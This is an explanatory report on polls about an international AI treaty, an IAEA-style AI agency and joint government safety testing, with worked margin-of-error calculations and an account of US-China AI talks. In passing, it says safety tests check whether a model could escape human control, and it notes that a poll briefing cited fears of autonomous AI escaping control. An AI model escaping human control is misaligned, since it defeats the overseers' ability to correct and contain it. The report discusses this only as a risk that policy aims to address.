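# Public opinion on an international AI treaty, a global AI agency and joint safety testing

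## What are people asked to support, and how is support measured?

Since 2023 pollsters, mainly in the United States and Britain, have asked people about international measures on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly a treaty limiting the most powerful AI, an international agency to inspect it, and joint safety testing by governments. The questions usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some instead use the term superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, or looser phrases such as "smarter-than-human" AI.

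Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023 for *What Does the Public Think About AI?*. Their overview, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concentrates on North America and Europe. They found general support for regulation and for international governance. Trust in technology companies was low to middling, and trust in governments was often not much higher. They also warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when.

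### A treaty, an agency and joint tests

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or forbids some kind of AI development or use. It could ban any attempt to build superintelligence, cap the computing power used to train a single model, or only commit states to keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Someone who favours the nuclear commitment may well reject the ban, so readers can learn little from a figure for "support for a treaty" unless they know which limit the pollster described.

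Proposals for an international AI agency are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and open their facilities to inspectors, who compare the declarations with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the declarations do not match the findings, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish states itself, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only the civilian sites they choose.

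In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea the following month, adding that only member states could create such a body.

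The nuclear analogy holds only in part. Inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Large data centres and their specialised chips are a closer counterpart to uranium because they are expensive, bulky and use a lot of electricity. In the nuclear case, the treaty sets the limit and a separate agency checks compliance. A respondent could support inspections but not a ban, or support a ban but distrust any international body that would police it.

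Joint testing means that two or more governments carry out or share safety evaluations of AI models. Testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape human control. In late 2024, for example, the British and American government institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model.

Much of the polling on "AI safety testing" is about testing by one country's own institute or by independent experts, which is a different proposal from joint testing by governments. For its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit, commissioned the pollster Deltapoll to interview people in nine countries in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. In Britain, 76% agreed with a proposal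 for tests by independent experts and 62% with one for a government-backed AI safety institute. As the centre reports them, the questions on these proposals did not mention governments working together.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI, and no international agency inspects it. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit what developers may build.

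Governments have gone further on safety testing. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States also founded an institute, which the Trump administration turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both countries belong to an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint testing exercises to compare their methods. China did not join, and the network has no power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release.

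The United States and China are holding separate talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade talks. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue. The announcement came in the same week as President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

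*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that the White House's official text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the two governments, while the Chinese State Council's refers to an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. This makes polls harder to interpret, because American respondents who have picked up his usage could take a question about banning superintelligence to be about banning AI in general.

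By November the agenda had grown somewhat. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent's aims for the talks included preventing misunderstandings, keeping human judgment in control and sharing best practices for testing advanced models. Sharing test methods is a step towards joint testing, but falls far short of American and Chinese evaluators examining the same model. Trump and Xi also met in China that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said at the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

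UDN reported that preparations pointed to 27 November for the next round of talks. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected only a system for notifying each other of incidents, not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece Caixin published on 24 November 2026, Gilad Abiri proposed a more ambitious subject for the talks, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

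### How to read a poll result

A poll's percentage applies to the population surveyed. "Adults" normally means everyone aged 18 or over. Registered voters are the people on the electoral roll, and likely voters are a smaller group that the pollster identifies by asking about past voting and plans to vote. American voters are on average older and better educated than American adults, so a poll of voters and a poll of adults can give different results on the same question even if nobody has changed their mind.

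How the pollster recruits respondents also matters. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. For a probability panel, the pollster selects people at random from the whole population, typically by drawing postal addresses and writing to them. This costs more, and many people decline the invitation, but the pollster knows each household's chance of being invited. With an opt-in panel, nobody knows how likely a given person was to join, or whether the people who join think differently about AI from those who never would.

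Pollsters correct part of the imbalance by weighting. Suppose women make up half the population but only 40% of the sample. The pollster counts each woman as 1.25 people and each man as 0.83, so that each sex makes up half the weighted total. Real schemes adjust for several traits at once. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, describes one used in January and February 2023. The pollster YouGov matched 4,095 American respondents down to 4,000 whose gender, age, race and education resembled those of a sample from the official American Community Survey. It then weighted the 4,000, partly by how they had voted in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

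Deltapoll conducted the interviews in the ten European countries in the same study. The researchers weighted the responses by age and gender within each country, then by the size of each country's population. They also removed people who had failed both attention checks, which cut the European sample from 10,500 to 9,350. Weighting by age and gender does not correct for a surplus of graduates or of people who follow politics closely, because weighting makes a sample representative only on the traits it uses.

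The margin of error measures how far a result may stray from the truth purely because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. Take a poll in which 60% of a simple random sample of 1,000 people support an AI treaty. With $p$ for the share and $n$ for the sample size, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.030,$$

or 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster repeated the exercise many times and computed the range afresh each time (here 57% to 63%), about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Among 300 respondents from one political party the margin at 60% support is already 5.5 points. And since a comparison of two polls contains the chance error of both, two such samples of 1,000 need to differ by more than about 4.3 points before chance becomes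 an unlikely explanation.

Weighting slightly widens the margin of error. If half of the 1,000 respondents count as 0.5 of a person each and the other half as 1.5, the poll is as precise as one with 800 equally weighted respondents, and the margin grows from 3 points to 3.4.

The margin of error covers only chance in who is sampled. It leaves out errors that come from the kind of person who joins an opt-in panel, from people who decline to answer, and from traits missing from the weights. It also leaves out the effects of leading questions, question order, and respondents who click through without reading. A larger sample does not shrink any of these errors. They can easily exceed a 3-point margin in polls on AI treaties, where most people have probably never thought about the proposal before the interview.

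The "don't know" share deserves as much attention as the headline figure. In the British government's nine-country survey, 40% of Germans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No more than 13% disagreed in any of the nine countries, so at least 47% of Germans took neither side. A newspaper could truthfully report either that Germans agree by three to one or that most Germans do not agree. Some pollsters leave out the "don't know" option or drop those answers before calculating percentages, and either choice raises the figure for support.

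Undecided respondents affect trends too. In 2023, Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans whether they agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", a statement earlier researchers had used in 2018. Agreement rose from 83% to 91%, while the "don't know" share fell by six points. Most of the net rise therefore corresponds to a drop in the share of people without an opinion, and only about two points to a drop in opposition.

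That statement also illustrates acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents. It is hard to imagine why someone would disagree with it, and the researchers concede in a footnote that a question of this kind "invites consent". They reasonably argue that because they kept the wording constant, the change over five years is more informative than the 91%.

Most questions about international measures present one proposal and ask whether the respondent supports or opposes it. One weakness of this format is that respondents can support a treaty or an agency without having to give up an alternative. Forced-choice questions make respondents pick between competing options, such as agreeing limits with other countries or staying ahead of China. These questions show people's priorities but can exaggerate the conflict between the options, since many people would like both. Researchers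 with more time and money also use policymaking simulations and conjoint experiments. In a simulation, respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a policy to find how much each one changes support.

### Two early surveys

The two 2023 surveys in the table are large, cover several countries and give later polls a baseline, but they contain little about the three international measures. One has questions about testing in general, which relate only indirectly to joint testing, and the other's published results cover only whether AI needs careful management.

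| Date | Country | Sample | Pollster | Sponsor or research team | Which of the three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January–8 February 2023 | United States | 4,000 adults | YouGov | Centre for the Governance of AI and academic partners (Dreksler and colleagues) | None in the preliminary results |
| 17 January–28 February 2023 | Ten European countries, including Britain | 9,350 adults | Deltapoll | The same team | None in the preliminary results |
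| 9–13 October 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 1,090 to 1,164 adults in each, 10,163 in all | Deltapoll | UK government (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) | Testing, by independent experts or a government-backed institute, not by governments jointly |

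## How many people want a treaty that limits powerful AI?

The most direct poll question on such a treaty comes from Britain. In October 2023, YouGov asked people there about an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, and 60% supported it. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned the poll. The only American figure on the same proposal is second-hand. The best-documented American surveys are about a treaty on autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision.

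### Britain: banning "smarter-than-human" AI

YouGov did the interviews on 18 and 19 October 2023, about two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) omits the sample size, the full treaty question, and the shares of respondents who opposed a treaty or did not know.

Other answers in the same poll allow a rough guess at how many people opposed the treaty and how many had no view. Respondents agreed by 74% to 8% that companies should have to register large training runs, and 18% did not know. They favoured slowing the growth of AI capabilities by 57% to 24%, which leaves 19% on neither side. If about a fifth of respondents also had no view on the treaty, then about a fifth opposed it, and supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one.

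ControlAI also reported the results by how people had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for the treaty was 60% among Remain voters and 69% among Leave voters. At first sight that cannot be right, because the total of 60% should lie somewhere between the two groups. But there is a third group, made up of people who did not vote in 2016, including everyone who was then too young. Suppose Remain voters were 34% of the sample, Leave voters 36% and the others 30%. With $s$ for support in the third group,

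$$0.34 \times 60 + 0.36 \times 69 + 0.30 \times s = 60,$$

which gives $s \approx 49$. Support of about 49% among non-voters would therefore produce the published figures. The real proportions may differ somewhat from these, but the third group has to be well below 60% in any case.

A mistake in the announcement is another possible explanation, since ControlAI also misdated the referendum to 2017. But on its "global watchdog" question, total support (78%) is also lower than support among both Remain voters (85%) and Leave voters (81%), which makes a mistake less likely. The same proportions would imply about 66% support among non-voters. Non-voters tend to follow politics less and to say "don't know" more often, which lowers their support for almost any proposal.

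More surprisingly, Leave voters, who had chosen to take Britain out of an international body, favoured the treaty by 9 points more than Remain voters did. ControlAI concluded, fairly, that the referendum vote does not strongly predict support for international AI rules, but the gap is probably not due to chance. Even with only 350 people in each camp, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. Age may explain part of the gap. Leave voters were older on average, and older people worry more about AI, at least in the United States. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35.

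In the same British poll, 74% agreed that public policy should aim to stop AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% wanted policy to prevent such abilities outright, the same share as supported the treaty. Support was therefore 14 points lower for stopping superhuman AI, whether by national policy or by treaty, than for slowing it down. The two groups of 60% may not be the same people. Some respondents may want Britain to forbid superhuman AI but distrust treaties, and others may accept a ban only if every country joins it.

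YouGov polled 2,344 adults across the United Kingdom for ControlAI again on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans and 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence, almost the same figures as in 2023. ControlAI reported no treaty question from that poll, so there is no later British figure on a treaty. The existing figure predates three years of rapid progress in AI, but the similar answers to the other questions in 2023 and early 2025 suggest that opinion on the ban itself had not changed much by then.

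### The United States: one second-hand figure

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has asked Americans about the treaty, apparently in nearly the same words. According to *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list maintained by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, 49% supported "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence" and 20% opposed it. The list gives no date or sample size. It is also imprecise in places. For example, it gives British support for a treaty as "over 60%", while ControlAI reported 60%. The American figure is useful because there is so little other evidence, but it is weak evidence.

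If it is accurate, about 31% of Americans took neither side. Among those who took a side, 71% were in favour. As in Britain, more people supported slowing AI down than banning it by treaty. Respondents supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities by 70% to 14%. That is 21 points more support than the treaty received, but this question included the word "quickly" and did not involve an international agreement, and the figures do not show which difference explains the gap.

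We found no national US poll from 2026 on a treaty limiting frontier AI, from either before or after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, though one may exist. The nearest question is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". After reading an argument for the idea and one against it, 55% of respondents supported it, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure.

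Shared standards are much weaker than a ban. Aviation agreements set rules for building and flying aircraft safely, and people don't generally see them as a limit on how good an aircraft may become. A respondent could therefore support shared standards for AI and still want American companies to build superintelligence as soon as they can meet those standards.

Independents were the most favourable group in that AIPI poll, at 60% to 16%, ahead of Democrats (55% to 28%) and Republicans (49% to 33%). A month earlier, in a Fox News (2026) poll of voters on 15–18 May, 51% said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% said it should act independently, effectively a tie. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Republicans thus leaned towards shared standards when AIPI asked about those alone, but preferred independence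 when Fox offered it as an alternative to coordination. Neither poll mentioned a treaty restricting what anyone may build.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Americans have given much more detailed answers about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without a human making the decision. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a policymaking simulation in which the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC) surveyed 3,610 registered voters on 16–23 February 2024.

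Under the treaty in the briefing, AI could still help a weapon search for and track its target, but a person would decide whether to fire. Member states would disclose how they used AI in their weapons, and a UN agency would inspect the weapons and enforce the rule. Members would also press other countries to adopt the ban. When asked whether the United States should actively work with other nations to create such a treaty, 81% of respondents were in favour, including 77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats.

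The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, using almost the same description. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains the questionnaire and results, shows 74% in favour and 26% opposed. Support was now almost equal among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), but lower among independents (63%). It also rose with education, from 69% among people who had not gone beyond high school to 87% among those with a postgraduate degree.

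Many respondents saw merit in both sides. One argument for the treaty warned of drone swarms firing on a city, and 81% found it convincing. The other, which 74% found convincing, was that nobody can know how such weapons will behave until they are in a real war. But 60% were also convinced by the argument that AI weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that countries which stayed outside the treaty would gain an advantage, and 64% by the argument that existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

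PPC also asked people to rate the treaty from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 meaning "just tolerable". While 66% rated it above 5, 74% went on to favour it, so at least 8% of respondents supported a treaty they had rated as just tolerable or worse.

These majorities are larger than AIPI's 49% partly because of how PPC collected the answers. In 2025, the share of PPC's respondents who refused or did not know rounds to zero, so nearly everyone took a side. Leaving out the undecided raises AIPI's figure from 49% to 71%, close to PPC's 74%. An older poll also suggests that support is lower without a briefing. AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports that in July 2023, 60% of 1,001 voters interviewed by YouGov thought military AI should be regulated internationally, similarly to nuclear weapons. But that question covered every military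 use of AI and did not mention a ban.

None of these results shows how many people want a treaty limiting frontier AI. The weapons treaty would restrict one use of AI, but developers could still train models of any capability. Its purpose is also easy to picture, since most people can imagine a machine shooting the wrong person. A limit on frontier AI would affect commercial products that people use every day, to prevent harms that experts still dispute.

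PPC's 2024 respondents considered a treaty under which states would agree on rules for large-scale AI programs, such as a rule that human operators can always shut them down, and create an agency to inspect them. Kull and colleagues found that 77% favoured it. Of the well-documented American results, this one is closest to the subject of frontier AI, but the treaty would not have banned anything, and member states would have filled in most of the rules later.

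### Did support for the weapons treaty really fall?

Between the two PPC surveys, support for the weapons treaty dropped from 81% to 74%. The first thing to check is whether chance could account for it. If both samples were simple random ones, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance alone) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{3610} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{1202}} \approx 0.0142,$$

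or 1.42 percentage points. The drop of 7 points is about 4.9 times that. If opinion had not changed, a gap this large would turn up in roughly one pair of surveys in a million.

Chance in drawing the samples is unlikely to explain the drop. The published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded drop could be as small as 6 points, but that is still 4.2 standard errors. Weighting makes both surveys less precise than their sample sizes suggest, but it would have to cut their effective sample sizes to about a sixth of the actual ones before the drop fell within the usual margin of error. PPC's stated margin for 2025 implies a much smaller reduction, from 1,202 respondents to the equivalent of about 1,100 equally weighted ones.

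PPC surveyed registered voters in 2024 but all adults in 2025, so the drop in support from 81% to 74% does not necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds. For example, if three in four adults are registered and their support stayed at 81%, support of 53% among unregistered adults would bring the total down to 74%. That 53% would be low, but not implausible for people who take less interest in politics.

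The panels that supplied respondents also changed, from Precision Sample in 2024 to Cint, Dynata and Prodege in 2025. All four are opt-in, and the standard error above does not account for differences in who joins them. PPC also adjusted the second sample, but not the first, for home ownership and marital status.

Answers to one question strongly suggest that the two samples contained different kinds of people. The share of respondents who had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI was 75% in February 2024 and 69% in summer 2025. Americans are unlikely to have heard less about AI after another year and a half of constant news coverage, so the second sample probably contained more people who do not follow the news. In that sample, 46% of independents had heard little or nothing about AI developments, compared with 31% of all respondents.

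The 2025 percentages imply that independents made up roughly 15% of the sample. If their share was similar in 2024, about 80% of them must have favoured the treaty then, against 63% in 2025. Unregistered adults are less likely to identify with a party, so adding them to the 2025 sample could explain much of that drop.

A change of sample should affect other questions too, which can be checked because PPC asked about five domestic proposals in both years. The table combines the 2024 results with those from the press release for the second survey, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

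| Proposal | All respondents, 2024 → 2025 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% → 74% | 77% → 75% | 85% → 77% |
| Government tests before release for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% → 79% | 76% → 84% | 88% → 81% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% → 78% | 74% → 82% | 82% → 78% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained it | 72% → 74% | 67% → 77% | 81% → 76% |
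| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83% → 80% | 83% → 83% | 85% → 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% → 80% | 83% → 83% | 86% → 78% |

The treaty lost more support than any of the domestic proposals, for which average support barely changed. This suggests that the sample doesn't explain the whole drop, but the results by party make that less certain. Democrats became less favourable to all six proposals, and their drop of 8 points on the treaty is no larger than their drop on the campaign deepfakes proposal. Republicans became much more favourable to the three proposals that give the federal government power over AI companies, but not to the treaty.

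Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the surveys. Partisans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it, which could explain why Republican support for federal tests and audits rose. That trust would not help a treaty with a UN agency, especially since the US government opposed such a ban, as the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) noted. If this explanation is right, support for the treaty fell furthest because it lacked the Republican gains that offset losses for tests, audits and disclosure, rather than because the public had turned against treaties. PPC's data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because measuring a real change would require sampling the same population from the same panels twice.

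### Opposing superintelligence without wanting a treaty

In several polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities opposed building superintelligence, or at least building it soon. None of the questions mentioned an international ban, though campaigners can easily present the results as support for one.

The most recent poll is by Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, which surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, on the technology site Tech.co, that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it if companies did build it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, including science, strategy and persuasion. This definition was useful because the president was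 applying the term to all kinds of AI at the time.

The same firm had surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The difference between this 64% and the later 58% doesn't show a decline in support, because adults were asked about a conditional pause, while registered voters were later asked about companies building a particular kind of system.

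The condition attached to a limit greatly affects how many people support it. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Some of that agreement is probably acquiescence, since disagreeing takes some boldness. But the statement also appeals to people who would welcome superintelligence once it is under control and would presumably reject a treaty that banned it permanently.

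Even a permanent ban can apply to one country alone. In September 2026 the pollster Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress to pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The bill would bind developers under American law, so someone could support it and still object to a treaty, for example because they do not trust other governments to keep their word or do not want foreign inspectors in American data centres. Someone else might oppose the bill because it applies to only one country, but accept the same ban in a treaty that covered everyone.

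Combining separate polls can't show how many people support a treaty either. In September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, and in Fox's poll in May, 51% preferred international coordination. If both figures hold for the same population, the share of voters who hold both views could be as low as 9%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, or as high as 51%, if everyone who wants coordination also opposes companies building superintelligence. Only a poll question about the treaty itself can narrow that range.

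## How many people want an international AI agency?

Pollsters have asked more directly about an international AI agency than about a treaty on frontier AI. In the United States, 77% of registered voters favoured an agency in February 2024, after reading a briefing and arguments on both sides. In Britain, 78% supported a "global watchdog" in October 2023. Support is much lower when people have to choose between an international body and other institutions, or when they are told that their country would give up some control.

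### American voters after a briefing

The American figure comes from a policymaking simulation that PPC ran with 3,610 registered voters, which also produced the 2024 result on autonomous weapons. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the simulation's whole text, and PPC changed it in response to their comments. PPC also used a readability formula to check that someone with a high-school education could follow the text.

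Respondents first read that AI had made many industries more efficient, might detect tumours earlier than doctors can, and could add several trillion dollars to the world economy. They also read that hostile groups might use it to take down energy grids, and that some experts considered such concerns exaggerated. PPC then explained that a government can wait until a product has harmed someone or step in beforehand, as it does when it requires tests of new drugs. Respondents assessed arguments for and against stepping in early, including the argument that it hampers innovation.

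Respondents considered the agency last of nine proposals, after seven domestic measures and the weapons treaty with its UN inspectors. This order may have raised support for the agency, because people who have just approved one international inspectorate have a reason to be consistent.

For this proposal, PPC added a briefing on "large-scale" AI. PPC told respondents that some experts feared highly intelligent and autonomous programs could escape human control and cause massive harm. It gave only one sentence to the experts who thought these fears were "neither realistic nor based on any evidence". Straight after that, it cited a recent survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly even human extinction. The briefing ended with the risk that someone might hack or misuse a powerful program.

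Under the proposal, countries that signed a treaty would agree on rules for developing and using large-scale AI. The rules would aim to ensure that human operators could always shut a program down, that it was secure against hacking and misuse, and that it did not cause major unintended problems. Members could add new rules as the technology changed. An international agency would inspect large-scale AI projects to see whether they followed the rules and help fix any problems. As under the weapons treaty, members would disclose information, accept inspections, and press other countries to do the same.

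PPC told respondents that earlier treaties on nuclear and "biochemical" weapons had served as the model. The comparison works for nuclear and chemical weapons, where international inspectors check compliance with the treaties, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

Respondents next read one argument for the proposal and one against. Kull and colleagues report that majorities in both parties found each argument convincing, but the one in favour did much better. One objection that convinced a majority was that international agencies may abuse their power, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

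Finally, 77% of respondents, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, said the United States should actively work with other countries to create the treaty and the agency. Kull and colleagues also compared congressional districts by partisan lean and found 70% support in very Republican districts and 79% in very Democratic ones.

The district results are less precise than the national result because PPC could match only 72% of respondents to a district and divided them into six groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people, which gives a margin of error of just over 4 points. Even so, support in very Republican districts was clearly above half. Most constituents in a safe Republican seat would probably agree with a member of Congress who voted for such an agency, provided they had read PPC's briefing.

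The agency that people accepted was fairly mild. Kull and colleagues describe it as having "intrusive powers", but respondents did not see that phrase in the proposal. The proposal mentioned inspections and help with fixing problems, but no penalties. According to the press release, the agency would develop international standards, whereas in the proposal the member states would write the rules. An agency that wrote its own rules would have more power over the United States, and support for it might be lower.

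The question also combined the rules and the agency. Someone who wanted a rule that humans can always shut AI down, but did not want foreign inspectors in American laboratories, had to accept or reject both. The 77% is therefore good evidence that briefed voters would accept the combination, but it doesn't show how many cared about the agency.

There is no newer figure from the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) to compare it with. The 2025 survey results, in PPC's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cover the weapons treaty but not an agency for large-scale AI.

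### A "global watchdog" in Britain

In the YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in October 2023, 78% of respondents supported a global watchdog to regulate AI, 8% opposed it and 14% took neither side. Among those who took a side, 91% were in favour.

Support was almost the same as in PPC's survey, but opposition was much lower than the up to 23% PPC found. The format probably explains part of this difference. Someone who has just read an argument against a proposal has a reason to oppose it, while someone hearing of the idea for the first time can easily say "don't know". If all the undecided British respondents had opposed the watchdog, opposition would have been 22%, about the same as in America.

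The 4-point gap between Remain voters (85%) and Leave voters (81%) could easily be due to chance, since with 350 people in each group the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 6 points. The high support among Leave voters is less surprising given that the one-line poll question didn't mention a budget, a court or foreign officials, which people tend to object to in a real international body.

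More people supported the watchdog than the treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, which had 60% support in the same poll. So at least 18% of respondents supported the watchdog but not the treaty.

ControlAI doesn't explain what the watchdog would do beyond regulating AI, so respondents could have imagined anything from a panel that publishes advice to an inspectorate that can enter data centres. The 78% shows that very few people in Britain disliked the general idea, but the poll didn't measure how many would accept an agency with particular powers.

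### When there are other options

Several surveys have made people choose between an international body and other institutions.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, a research organisation, report a survey of 2,000 American adults. They ran it in March and April 2025 using RAND's American Life Panel. Funding for the survey came from RAND's operating income and from philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which draws on the same survey.

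Respondents answered a question about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The options appeared in random order.

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. The multinational partnership and the public-private partnership came next, ahead of the US government and private firms. Sargent and colleagues write that more than half of respondents chose one of the two partnerships, but this counts only people who picked one of the substantive options. It also combines two quite different arrangements, since a public-private partnership could consist of just the US government and an American company.

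The paper's text does not give the exact share for each answer, but it is possible to work out some limits. Let $n$ be the share of all respondents who chose "none of the above". Since this was the most popular answer, neither partnership can have had more than $n$, and the two together had at most $2n$. They also had more than half of the remaining answers, so

$$2n > \frac{1-n}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n > \frac{1}{5}.$$

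More than a fifth of respondents therefore trusted none of the listed institutions or had no opinion. This also means the multinational partnership did not have a majority. If 30% chose "none of the above", for example, "more than half" of the others could be as little as 36% of all respondents, split between the two partnerships.

The words "manage and operate" further limit what the result shows. The IAEA inspects nuclear power stations but does not run them. Someone who wanted private firms to operate advanced AI and an international agency to inspect it would have answered "private firms" and still supported PPC's proposal. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people were more likely to have a view on who runs AI systems than on the design of oversight. That is reasonable, but people who chose a multinational partnership could have wanted either an international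 laboratory or an inspectorate.

The survey also asked respondents how important it was that a responsible entity should monitor and oversee the most capable AI. Almost half (48%) gave the highest rating, and 78% gave at least 6 out of 10. Sargent and colleagues estimated how this rating and several other traits were related to a person's choice of institution. Each extra point of importance multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by $e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$, so a person who rated monitoring at 10 would have about 2.8 times the odds of an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5. The same difference multiplies the odds of choosing the US government by only about 1.7, and it reduces the odds of choosing private firms. People who care about monitoring apparently see a multinational body as a good place for it, which fits an inspection agency better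 than the headline result does.

In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop "expert-level" AI, and asked the same question about "superhuman" AI. International scientific organisations were the most popular choice, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and technology companies. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the national agencies as a very close second.

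The ranking varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette measured this by asking which of various things AI can already do.

| Knowledge of AI (share of respondents) | Top two choices for expert-level AI | Top two choices for superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| High (24%) | International scientific organisations, independent scientific organisations | International scientific organisations, independent scientific organisations |
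| Moderate (61%) | International scientific organisations, national agencies | National agencies, international scientific organisations |
| Low (15%) | Technology companies, international scientific organisations | Technology companies, national agencies |

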